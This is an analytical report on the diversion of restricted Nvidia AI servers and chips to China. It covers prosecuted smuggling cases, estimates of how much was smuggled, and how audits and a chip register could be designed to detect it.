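Supermicro had already looked for diversion after its auditor, EY, resigned in the middle of an audit in 2024. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a board member led the review, which covered 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. Court records place the alleged scheme in the same period. Eleven transactions are a small sample for a company of Supermicro's size, and even if one of them had been a sale to Company-1, the file would have contained papers naming a plausible end user in Southeast Asia.

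The FBI, BIS and the Justice Department's National Security Division investigated the case. According to Epoch AI, BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, though the Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first aroused suspicion. Prosecutors describe encrypted messages in which the participants discussed quantities, destinations in China and ways to keep compliance staff from finding out. Auditors could not have asked to see these messages, which are much more informative than the sales file.

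Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that his sentencing is set for September 2027. The plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw knew. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and his trial is due to start in March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

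### A written promise and false shipping papers

Hao Global, a small company in Sugar Land, Texas, bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina without needing an accomplice inside a server builder. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, founded it in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, then began buying the chips. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, he acknowledged in writing that they had to stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export.

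The supplier was making a domestic sale, so it needed no licence and made no export filing. An ordinary know-your-customer check would have shown a Texas company registered ten years earlier, which probably looked reassuring. A visit would have been more useful, because Hsu was operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address.

US attorney Nicholas Ganjei called Hao Global a shell company with almost no assets. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), Ganjei traced more than $50 million in wire transfers to companies and individuals with ties to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong. Payments from third parties are also a standard red flag, and these would have been a more reliable guide to the real customers than anything Hsu signed.

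Hsu's first sale involved $10.8 million worth of chips. He traveled to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect them, and his paperwork then described the shipment as computer servers. It went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Other shipments were declared as adapters. The vague descriptions worked because freight forwarders and customs officers mostly process shipments based on what the shipper declares.

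Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu had been arrested by May, and he and his company pleaded guilty that autumn in what Ganjei described as the first conviction in an AI diversion case. His sentencing was scheduled for February 2026.

News reports give different amounts. The $160 million in KEDT's headline covers what Hsu bought or tried to buy, while prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China. This fits Ganjei's statement that the authorities kept roughly $100 million more from leaving. Epoch AI cites a figure of 1,776 chips from the plea deal, which would make them worth about $28,000 each, a normal price for an H100. The authorities probably stopped about two-thirds of the planned trade by value, but only after many chips had left.

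Prosecutors announced two related arrests along with Hsu's plea. They accuse Fanyue Gong of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. An undercover agent watched the work in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing parent, with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabeled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

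If the charges are true, the labels on these chips would have matched their paperwork and inspectors would have looked at the chips, so a consistency check would have found nothing wrong.

### Replicas in the warehouse

In August 2025, Supermicro audited Company-1, which claimed to be storing its servers in rented warehouse space. Prosecutors allege that the servers had already gone to China and that the conspirators had put thousands of non-working replicas in their place.

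The replicas looked like the real servers and carried labels and serial number stickers. An auditor who counted the boxes would have found the right number, and the serial numbers on the stickers could also have matched the sales records.

In December 2025, the Commerce Department conducted its own post-shipment verification of the same purchases described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for this visit and that Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer. A warehouse surveillance camera recorded the preparations. The Justice Department calls this an "attempt to pass" the inspection but does not say what the officer concluded, so the replicas may not have fooled the officer.

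Even perfect replicas could not hide the fact that a customer was keeping very expensive, sought-after servers in boxes. Servers in storage earn nothing and lose value quickly as newer models arrive. A delay of a few weeks is normal while a data center waits for power, but thousands of servers still in a warehouse three months after delivery need an explanation, whatever their labels show. Inspectors would also have exposed the replicas by turning on a few at random, though that check depends on how they choose their samples.

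In an earlier case, a broker who called himself William was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. According to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the order's size triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to confirm that the equipment had been installed properly. Epoch AI lists the order among its diversion cases, at 2,400 H100-equivalents.

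This evidence is weaker than in the two cases with guilty pleas because it comes from a broker who used a false name and had an interest in sounding capable. If his account is right, the inspectors were checking whether the servers were properly installed. Servers could pass that inspection and be shipped elsewhere a month later. A buyer who intended to keep the servers in place and rent them to somebody else could also have passed.

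Inspectors from the server builder, the chip maker and the government all had a reason to visit customers in these cases, but each visit was announced or predictable enough for someone to prepare for it. The recyclers' auditors' failures are easier to excuse, because the companies they inspected mostly handled scrap, where no single item was worth much.

### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, buys Nvidia hardware and rents out computing power from data centers in the region. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's type of accelerator). Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites containing the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. Both GPU counts come from press reporting that Epoch AI quotes.

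The difference is 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports. Epoch AI values them at about $1.7 billion and estimates that 80 percent are B200s. The gap is too large to be a rounding error, but it comes from comparing an import total with a count made at particular sites, and the two could differ for lawful reasons. Some chips could have been in transit, in storage, at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, or with another company that had bought them legally. Epoch AI therefore includes zero in its range for the number of chips that Megaspeed diverted.

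Both companies reject the suspicion. Nvidia has said that its inquiry and site visits gave it no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the products, and Megaspeed has said that it follows US export rules. Their answers would be more convincing with a list accounting for the other 50,000 chips. Nvidia knows the serial numbers of the chips it makes, and Megaspeed presumably knows which ones it has installed, so an outsider with both lists could considerably narrow down which chips might have been diverted.

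C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a web of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. Such ties don't show where any chip is, but they would matter legally if the company's ultimate parent turned out to have its headquarters in China.

US officials have taken an interest in the company, which Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* described in November 2026 as under scrutiny for possible diversion, without mentioning any charges. This case has come closer than any other to being exposed by a count, but it remains unresolved a year later because nobody has published the list behind the count.

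### Export papers and trade records

Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 on charges that they helped forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. As in New York, the accused reportedly include people at the companies whose records an investigator would consult first, in this case a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees.

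Chen (2026) writes in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* that Albatron, a Taiwanese technology company, was also reportedly involved, and that prosecutors in the port city of Keelung had detained people.

ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* reports that Supermicro denied being a target of the investigation in Taiwan, gave the authorities access to employees' workspaces and devices, and credited its cooperation with the seizure of 50 servers. Supermicro says it sold the servers to an authorized reseller and that somebody then obtained them by deceit. Approving the first buyer did not vet the second, much as in the example of the chain of four sales, but the authorities found these servers before they left Taiwan.

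Some shippers barely conceal what they are sending. C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade data and other records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. That is roughly the price of one eight-chip server, so the shippers may well have been small traders.

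C4ADS counted only chips that the trade records named explicitly, so in each case someone had declared a restricted product and shipped it anyway. Anyone who compares the declared product with the destination can therefore find such a diversion with little effort. The method misses shippers who describe the goods as something else, as Hsu did. It works best on people who are careless or who believe, perhaps correctly, that officials in the transit country have no reason to enforce an American rule.

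### Fifty-six chips in university contracts

Chinese public institutions publish records of many of their purchases. C4ADS read contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million). C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes the method.

Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, and the chips were often a small part of a much larger order for equipment from several makers. Local resellers not authorized by Nvidia handled many of the sales. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, contracted for four A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator. C4ADS traced the supplier to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group, and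 found that it was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

No one had certified or audited these sales, so an American inspector had no false statement to uncover. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, as Epoch AI points out, which is why a university can publish the contract. The usual red flags don't help either, because a purchase of four chips for a stated purpose such as managing communications doesn't look disproportionate, and no manufacturer would send a team to inspect it.

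The contracts are good evidence that someone in China was selling restricted chips, but they don't show how the chips got there. The A100 has needed a licence for export to China since October 2022, but a chip imported before then and sold from a reseller's stock three years later would leave the same contract as a smuggled one. C4ADS's examples also vary in strength. Shanghai Maritime University's entry was a tender, not yet awarded, for two data center chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. Peking University's medical campus is listed for networking equipment that speeds up connections between chips, not for the chips themselves.

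C4ADS also emphasizes the institutions' connections to China's military and security services. Some of these are indirect. The maritime university, for instance, has supplied a design institute that ultimately belongs to a state shipbuilder with defense business. Such a connection would be a good reason for BIS to refuse a licence, but it doesn't show that any particular chip was used for military work.

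The total of 56 is certainly too low. C4ADS searched about six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named, so a university whose contract mentions only "one AI server" would not appear. Private companies, which probably buy far more chips, publish no such contracts.

### How Supermicro and Nvidia responded

Supermicro treated its case as the misconduct of a few people. It cut ties with all three defendants and appointed an acting chief compliance officer. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that the company was a victim. In August 2026, an investigation led by independent directors reported no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme. By then, the company had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, and had dismissed some of them.

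The directors hired an outside law firm and forensic accountants, and examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who bought restricted products. This is a better design than the review of 11 transactions, but Gerut notes that Supermicro published few details, so outsiders cannot judge how it chose the other customers or whether anyone visited them. The directors' investigation found no evidence that Supermicro had sold controlled products to banned companies. That could be true even if the scheme used a permitted company as the buyer on paper. Since the indictment, a federal grand jury in New York and the Securities and Exchange Commission have demanded documents from the company.

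Nvidia at first denied that there was a problem. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and pointed to the size of the newest systems. Prosecutors now allege that half a billion dollars' worth of servers went to China in the weeks around that statement. Huang may not have known this, but nobody has a systematic way of collecting evidence of diversion, so the lack of it means little. Size is also no great obstacle to smugglers who use ordinary freight companies.

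Nvidia changed its argument after the indictment. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*, it called diversion "a losing proposition" because it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and it described enforcement as rigorous and effective. Support matters for machines this complex, so the threat of losing it should deter some buyers. But William's customer was apparently willing to pay about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI puts resale prices at as much as 1.5 to 2 times what the server builders charge. Buyers who pay that premium evidently expect the machines to be worth it without Nvidia's support.

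Nvidia has since become stricter. Chen reported in July 2026 that the Supermicro investigations were pushing it to tighten its checks on servers further. In November, a week after the new American licence rules, it told server builders including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report on CNA. The report's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary.

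The halt is a serious step for Nvidia, which booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though some of that revenue came from Taiwan and China. It shows that a chip maker can control its partners' sales when it wants to. But the halt applies to every buyer in four countries, including those that have done nothing wrong. One cloud company, Aolani, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence. If Nvidia could reliably tell which customers still had their servers, it could have kept supplying them once their licences were in order and concentrated on the others.

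### The cases that nobody has found

Each of these cases is known because something went wrong for the people involved. Agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta, an undercover officer watched a warehouse, a camera recorded the replicas, and universities published contracts. If the paperwork had been consistent, nobody had visited the site and the buyer had kept quiet, a diversion would look like an ordinary sale to Southeast Asia in the records. The known cases may therefore overrepresent smugglers who were careless or whose operations grew too large to overlook, and they can't show which methods are most common. The number of chips that went undetected has to be estimated statistically.

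Case records also can't show how often a check works. The indictment made Supermicro's audit of Company-1 public, but the company's audits of honest customers are not public. If staged equipment stood in one of 100 warehouses the company inspected that year, its auditors' record would look very different than if it stood in three of five. Audits' deterrent effect is as hard to see as their failures, because a smuggler who canceled an order for fear of a check would leave no case.

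Detection times vary widely even among the known cases. Agents stopped one of Hsu's shipments about three months after his first one left for Singapore, well within the six months that Grunewald proposes. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors date the start of the conspiracy to around October 2023, and the Commerce Department's inspection came 26 months later. Schemes that began in 2025 or 2026 may take as long to surface, so the known cases may undercount diversion in those years.

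The chips mostly can't be traced past the Chinese border. Prosecutors in Hsu's case did not speculate about how the chips were being used or whether a foreign government was involved. An H100 that went through Hong Kong in 2024 could be in use at a commercial data center or a military laboratory, or it could have been resold several times since.

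## Estimates of how many AI chips were diverted

Three groups have estimated how much restricted computing power smugglers brought into China, including smuggling that no prosecutor or journalist has found. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. At the upper end, smuggled chips would provide most of China's capacity. These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

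Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on known diversions outside China and the other on sellers inside China. Every smuggled chip should be diverted outside China and then sold inside it, so the two totals should roughly agree.

### Scaling up the known cases

The first method starts with 12 alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, since many were newer and faster than an H100. The cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of this computing power. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed.

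Epoch AI then discounts the doubtful allegations, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also reduces the total by about 20 percent in case the reports are wrong or exaggerated. Finally, it divides by its estimate of the share of smuggling that has come to light. Because these inputs are uncertain, it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. The median result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

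A rough version that uses the middle of each range shows where the numbers come from:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Alleged diversions | 282,000 |
| Count three-quarters of Supermicro and half of Megaspeed | 191,000 |
| Take off 20 percent for inaccurate reports | 153,000 |
| Scale up if 10 percent of smuggling was detected | 1,530,000 |
| Scale up if 25 percent was detected | 612,000 |
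| Scale up if 80 percent was detected | 191,000 |

The results for 10 and 80 percent are close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval for this route, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for that rate, with a median of 25, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5. The discrepancy barely affects the middle estimate, but using 60 percent would raise the lowest figure in the table from 191,000 to 255,000.

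Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on figures for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. This is reasonable for a company that kept records, but detection also depends on luck. Taiwanese authorities discovered the server exports they prosecuted in August 2026 while investigating drug smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

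The method also makes new cases hard to interpret. If investigators uncover another 10,000 chips and the assumed detection rate stays at 25 percent, the estimate rises by 40,000 before any discount. But the earlier total may have been right, and investigators may have found a larger share of it.

New allegations keep emerging. *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (Diario TI) reports that in October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million, allegedly sent to China in 2023 and 2024. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a much larger claim. Two people told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. How many of these Megaspeed bought itself is unclear,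 and the company denies smuggling. If the claim is true and the overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases is small, the alleged total would nearly double.

The Megaspeed entry could also be revised down. Nvidia has since said that it visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there. Removing Megaspeed from the rough calculation lowers the 25 percent result from 612,000 to about 434,000. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Grunewald.

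### Counting sellers in China

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI took most of its inputs from Grunewald and Fist's 2025 CNAS working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and contacted 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number when they searched Chinese marketplaces. To allow for fake sellers and sellers that don't advertise, they assumed a range of 38 to 150 sellers.

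Sales per seller are much less certain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, would have sold 120,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips.

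For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States blocked sales of the H20 and the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought in at least $1 billion worth of chips. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for $400 million of that. Epoch AI's median estimate for the two years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

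The total of 120,000 chips sold in 2024 depends heavily on a few big sellers. According to Grunewald and Fist, news reports suggest average sales of only about 200 chips per seller per year. At that rate, the 75 sellers would have sold 15,000 chips in 2024. Grunewald and Fist chose a higher range because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. These orders are good evidence that big sellers exist, but not of how many there are. Sellers may also supply each other, in which case the total would include some chips twice.

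Epoch AI combines the routes by taking a weighted average of a random draw from each, giving the first route more weight. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the second route's 700,000, because both distributions include a few extremely high values that pull the averages up. Averaging also makes the interval narrower than either route's own. The narrower interval is justified if the routes' errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out, but both routes use some of the same press reports. Five of the 12 alleged diversions, all among the smaller ones, also appear in Epoch AI's evidence on resale.

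### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist made an estimate only for 2024, with a median of about 140,000 chips. They gave a 75 percent chance that smuggling took place mainly through many small sellers, a 20 percent chance that cloud companies set up as fronts were diverting chips as well, and a 5 percent chance that their whole framework was wrong. In 2023, they had thought it as likely as not that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

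*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Zakaria's median for 2025 was initially 240,000 H100-equivalents. After the Supermicro charges of March 2026 became public, he raised his lower bound for smuggling, which increased the median to 312,000. Epoch AI dates this estimate to April 2025, but it must have been made after the charges.

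| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggled computing power comes from assumptions about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, compared with 216,000 for ChinaTalk. But Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were B200s or B300s, each with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

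The three estimates are not independent, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's second method uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for feedback. All three estimates rely on largely the same newspaper investigations. If the Wall Street Journal's count of sellers was badly wrong, all three would be wrong in the same direction.

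ChinaTalk reports one separate check, by Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino, who estimated the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He reached nearly the same total for China as Zakaria, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The check supports the overall total more than the smuggling figure, because doubling Zakaria's estimate of smuggling would raise the total to only about 3.3 million, well within his margin of error.

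### Later estimates and Nvidia's objections

Customs statistics offer evidence that doesn't depend on journalists finding sellers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's median chip count. Smuggling would explain the gap well, since the exporter has more reason than the Chinese importer to misdescribe the goods. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when an importer records where goods were made and the exporter records only their next stop.

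*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a far higher figure, stating that restricted Nvidia chips with a power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Tom's Hardware converts this to 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s, but notes that SemiAnalysis had not disclosed the number of chips or the mix of models. The 1.5 million B200s would provide about 3.75 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's total for China even with rented chips included. The power figure may also cover cooling and other equipment, which would mean fewer chips, and it may include shipments from 2026.

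Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. This figure needs caution because Epoch AI's April report gives a median of 466,000 chips, with an interval that ends at about 1.1 million.

Nvidia has not given a total of its own. It dismissed smuggling claims as "tall tales", citing the size of its hardware, as Fortune reported. It answered the Financial Times' $1 billion figure, which Epoch AI later used, by arguing that bootleg datacenters are a "losing proposition", an argument it repeated after the Supermicro charges, according to Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a 'losing proposition'* (2025). Nvidia did not dispute the figure in either response. The argument about size now looks weaker, because Bloomberg found two Blackwell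 racks, each as big as an industrial refrigerator, listed as collateral in Chinese bank documents, according to il Giornale's *Nvidia, trovati in Cina i chip esportati illegalmente*.

Nvidia's better argument is that diverted chips are a small share of its total. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* reports that after a security firm found 32 B300s in China Telecom's network, the company replied that tens of millions of its GPUs were operating in approved countries. Epoch AI's estimate of 3 percent is compatible with this. Diversion on that scale can be minor for Nvidia and still supply a third of China's computing power.

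### What a penalty would have to be

The detection rate also affects whether smuggling pays. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, a broker identified only as "Mike" handled 4,800 chips bought for $180 million and resold for $230 million, a gain of $50 million. If he had a 25 percent chance of being punished and kept the gain either way, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million for the deal to lose money on average. That threshold would be $500 million with a 10 percent chance of punishment and $62.5 million with an 80 percent chance.

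If the servers are seized before he resells them, he loses his $180 million. If that happens in a quarter of attempts and he gains $50 million in the rest, he loses $7.5 million per attempt on average, even without a fine.

Penalties above $200 million are possible but rare. Grunewald and Fist think that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty that large, and BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023 for sales to Huawei. But in the year before May 2026, BIS announced a total of nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for all smuggling of semiconductor technology to China, according to Fortune (2026). A shell company with no assets can also ignore a fine of any size, though its owner may still fear prison.

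This example assumes that a seller has a 25 percent chance of being punished, whereas Epoch AI's 25 percent is the share of smuggled computing power that has been detected. If one large smuggler moved 25,000 chips and 99 small ones moved 75,000 between them, catching only the large one would mean detecting 25 percent of the volume but punishing 1 percent of the smugglers. Epoch AI also counts a deal as detected once a newspaper describes it, even if nobody has charged the broker. Its list includes Mike's deal, for example, although it gives only his first name, or perhaps an alias.

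### What the totals say about paper checks

If the estimates are roughly right, hundreds of thousands of chips reached China despite contracts, customer checks and export papers. Very few of them can be identified in trade records. If each of the 50 shipments that C4ADS identified contained one eight-chip server, they would total about 400 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. The estimates can't show how often paper checks fail, because nobody knows how many smugglers sellers turned away or how many gave up when asked for documents.

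The estimates also stop at the end of 2025, before the licence rules of November 2026. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, expects those rules to push smuggling into countries they don't cover.

None of the three estimates compares certified sales channels with uncertified ones. The closest thing to certification is Nvidia's Cloud Partner status, which both Megaspeed and the Singaporean company Aperia obtained. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation, according to Grunewald. Together the two companies account for about 43 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. That share may reflect weak vetting by Nvidia, but Cloud Partners may also buy a large share of the chips sold in the region. A fair comparison would need the numbers of chips sold and diverted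 for companies with the status and for those without it.

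## How many inspections are needed and who should pay the auditor

Somebody discovered the gap at Megaspeed by comparing the company's imports with Nvidia's count of the machines at its sites. To do the same elsewhere, an inspector needs a list of the chips that should be in a building and has to check enough of them to detect a shortage. The inspector must also be willing to report the shortage, even if the company that caused it is paying for the inspection.

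### A register to check against

The register that Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up would list chips' serial numbers and owners. An inspector would also need the address where each chip is installed. The register would be easiest to fill at the factory, because few companies make these chips and Nvidia already knows its serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which is about treaties rather than export law, describes factory inspections with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, and rates them highly feasible within a year. These inspections would make it hard for a manufacturer to leave chips off the register.

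After that, the register would depend on sellers to report each new owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests holding the latest recorded owner responsible if somebody diverts a chip. Under that rule, the Osaka reseller in the earlier chain of four sales would want to record the Nagoya company as the new owner immediately, because the reseller would be responsible for 1,000 H100s until it did. The threat is weaker against a company like Hao Global, which had almost no assets to lose. A dishonest seller could also record a sale to a company that it had set up itself.

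Reexports are the largest gap in the register. Avellar and Grunewald want to include them but concede that this requires cooperation from foreign resellers and governments, which may not be available everywhere. If a reseller in Singapore sends servers to Jakarta and tells nobody, the register will still show them in Singapore. The incorrect entry is still useful because an inspector who goes to the Singapore address will find the servers missing.

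Chips with no entry are harder to find. Those already abroad when the register opened would appear only if their owners declared them, and an owner that had sold 200 of its 1,000 chips could declare 800. BIS would have to compare these declarations with older sales records. Grunewald and Fist (2025) called for a notification requirement for AI chips and regular audits of distributors' sales data, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The distributors' data could fill in part of the sales history, but the audits would be voluntary.

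The register would also have to record chips that are replaced after ordinary breakdowns. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. If nobody recorded the replacements, an honest operator would soon have missing chips to explain. But if BIS accepted operators' word that chips had failed, a dishonest operator could sell a few dozen working chips a year and report them as broken.

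### How many chips to check

Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at a data center and 5 percent of them are missing. If an inspector picks one entry at random and looks for that chip, there is a 95 percent chance that it is there. The chance that two randomly picked chips are both there is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, and each further check multiplies it by 0.95 again. In general, if a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, *n* random checks find at least one gap with probability

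P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With 5 percent missing, 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. The number rises quickly as the missing share falls:

| Share missing | Checks for a 95 percent chance | Checks if half the replicas pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 | 11 |
| 20 percent | 14 | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 119 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The right-hand column assumes that the owner has replaced every missing chip with a replica, and that each replica has a 50 percent chance of passing. A check is then half as likely to expose a problem, so the formula uses *f*/2 instead of *f*.

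The number of checks needed barely depends on the data center's size unless the data center is small. If five of 100 chips are missing, the inspector needs 45 checks, compared with 59 in a large data center with the same share missing, because each chip found in place noticeably raises the chance that the next one checked is missing.

How the inspector picks the chips matters more. The formula works only if the inspector draws serial numbers from the register and then looks for those chips. An inspector who picks chips from the racks will never pick a missing one. The checks should also be in different servers, because smugglers usually take whole servers, and eight checks in one server then reveal little more than one. If the owner learns the selection in advance, even 119 checks may find nothing.

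The figures for replicas may still be optimistic. They are calculated as if an inspector had an independent chance of spotting each replica, but replicas from the same workshop probably look alike, so an inspector who can't recognize the first probably won't recognize the hundredth. If half of all inspectors can spot the replicas and the other half can't, the chance of detection never rises above 50 percent, however many chips each inspector checks.

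A better test would therefore help more than a larger sample. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number, then turning some on and checking their identity with a cryptographic key that the manufacturer built in. They also want inspectors to verify who is showing them around. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the warehouse's local law firm.

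Random checks are poor at finding small losses. If 200 of the 10,000 chips are gone, the inspector needs 149 checks, which is manageable. If only 20 are gone, the inspector needs 1,497, and it would be quicker to count all the servers, since 10,000 chips fill only 1,250 of them. An inspector should do both, because a count reveals even one missing server unless someone has replaced it with a replica, and spot checks help catch replicas.

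### Seventy visits a month

Grunewald recommends that an auditor visit sites at random, check that the number of servers is right and look closely at a few. He estimates that about 70 such visits a month for every million chips would meet his target of a 95 percent chance of detection within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

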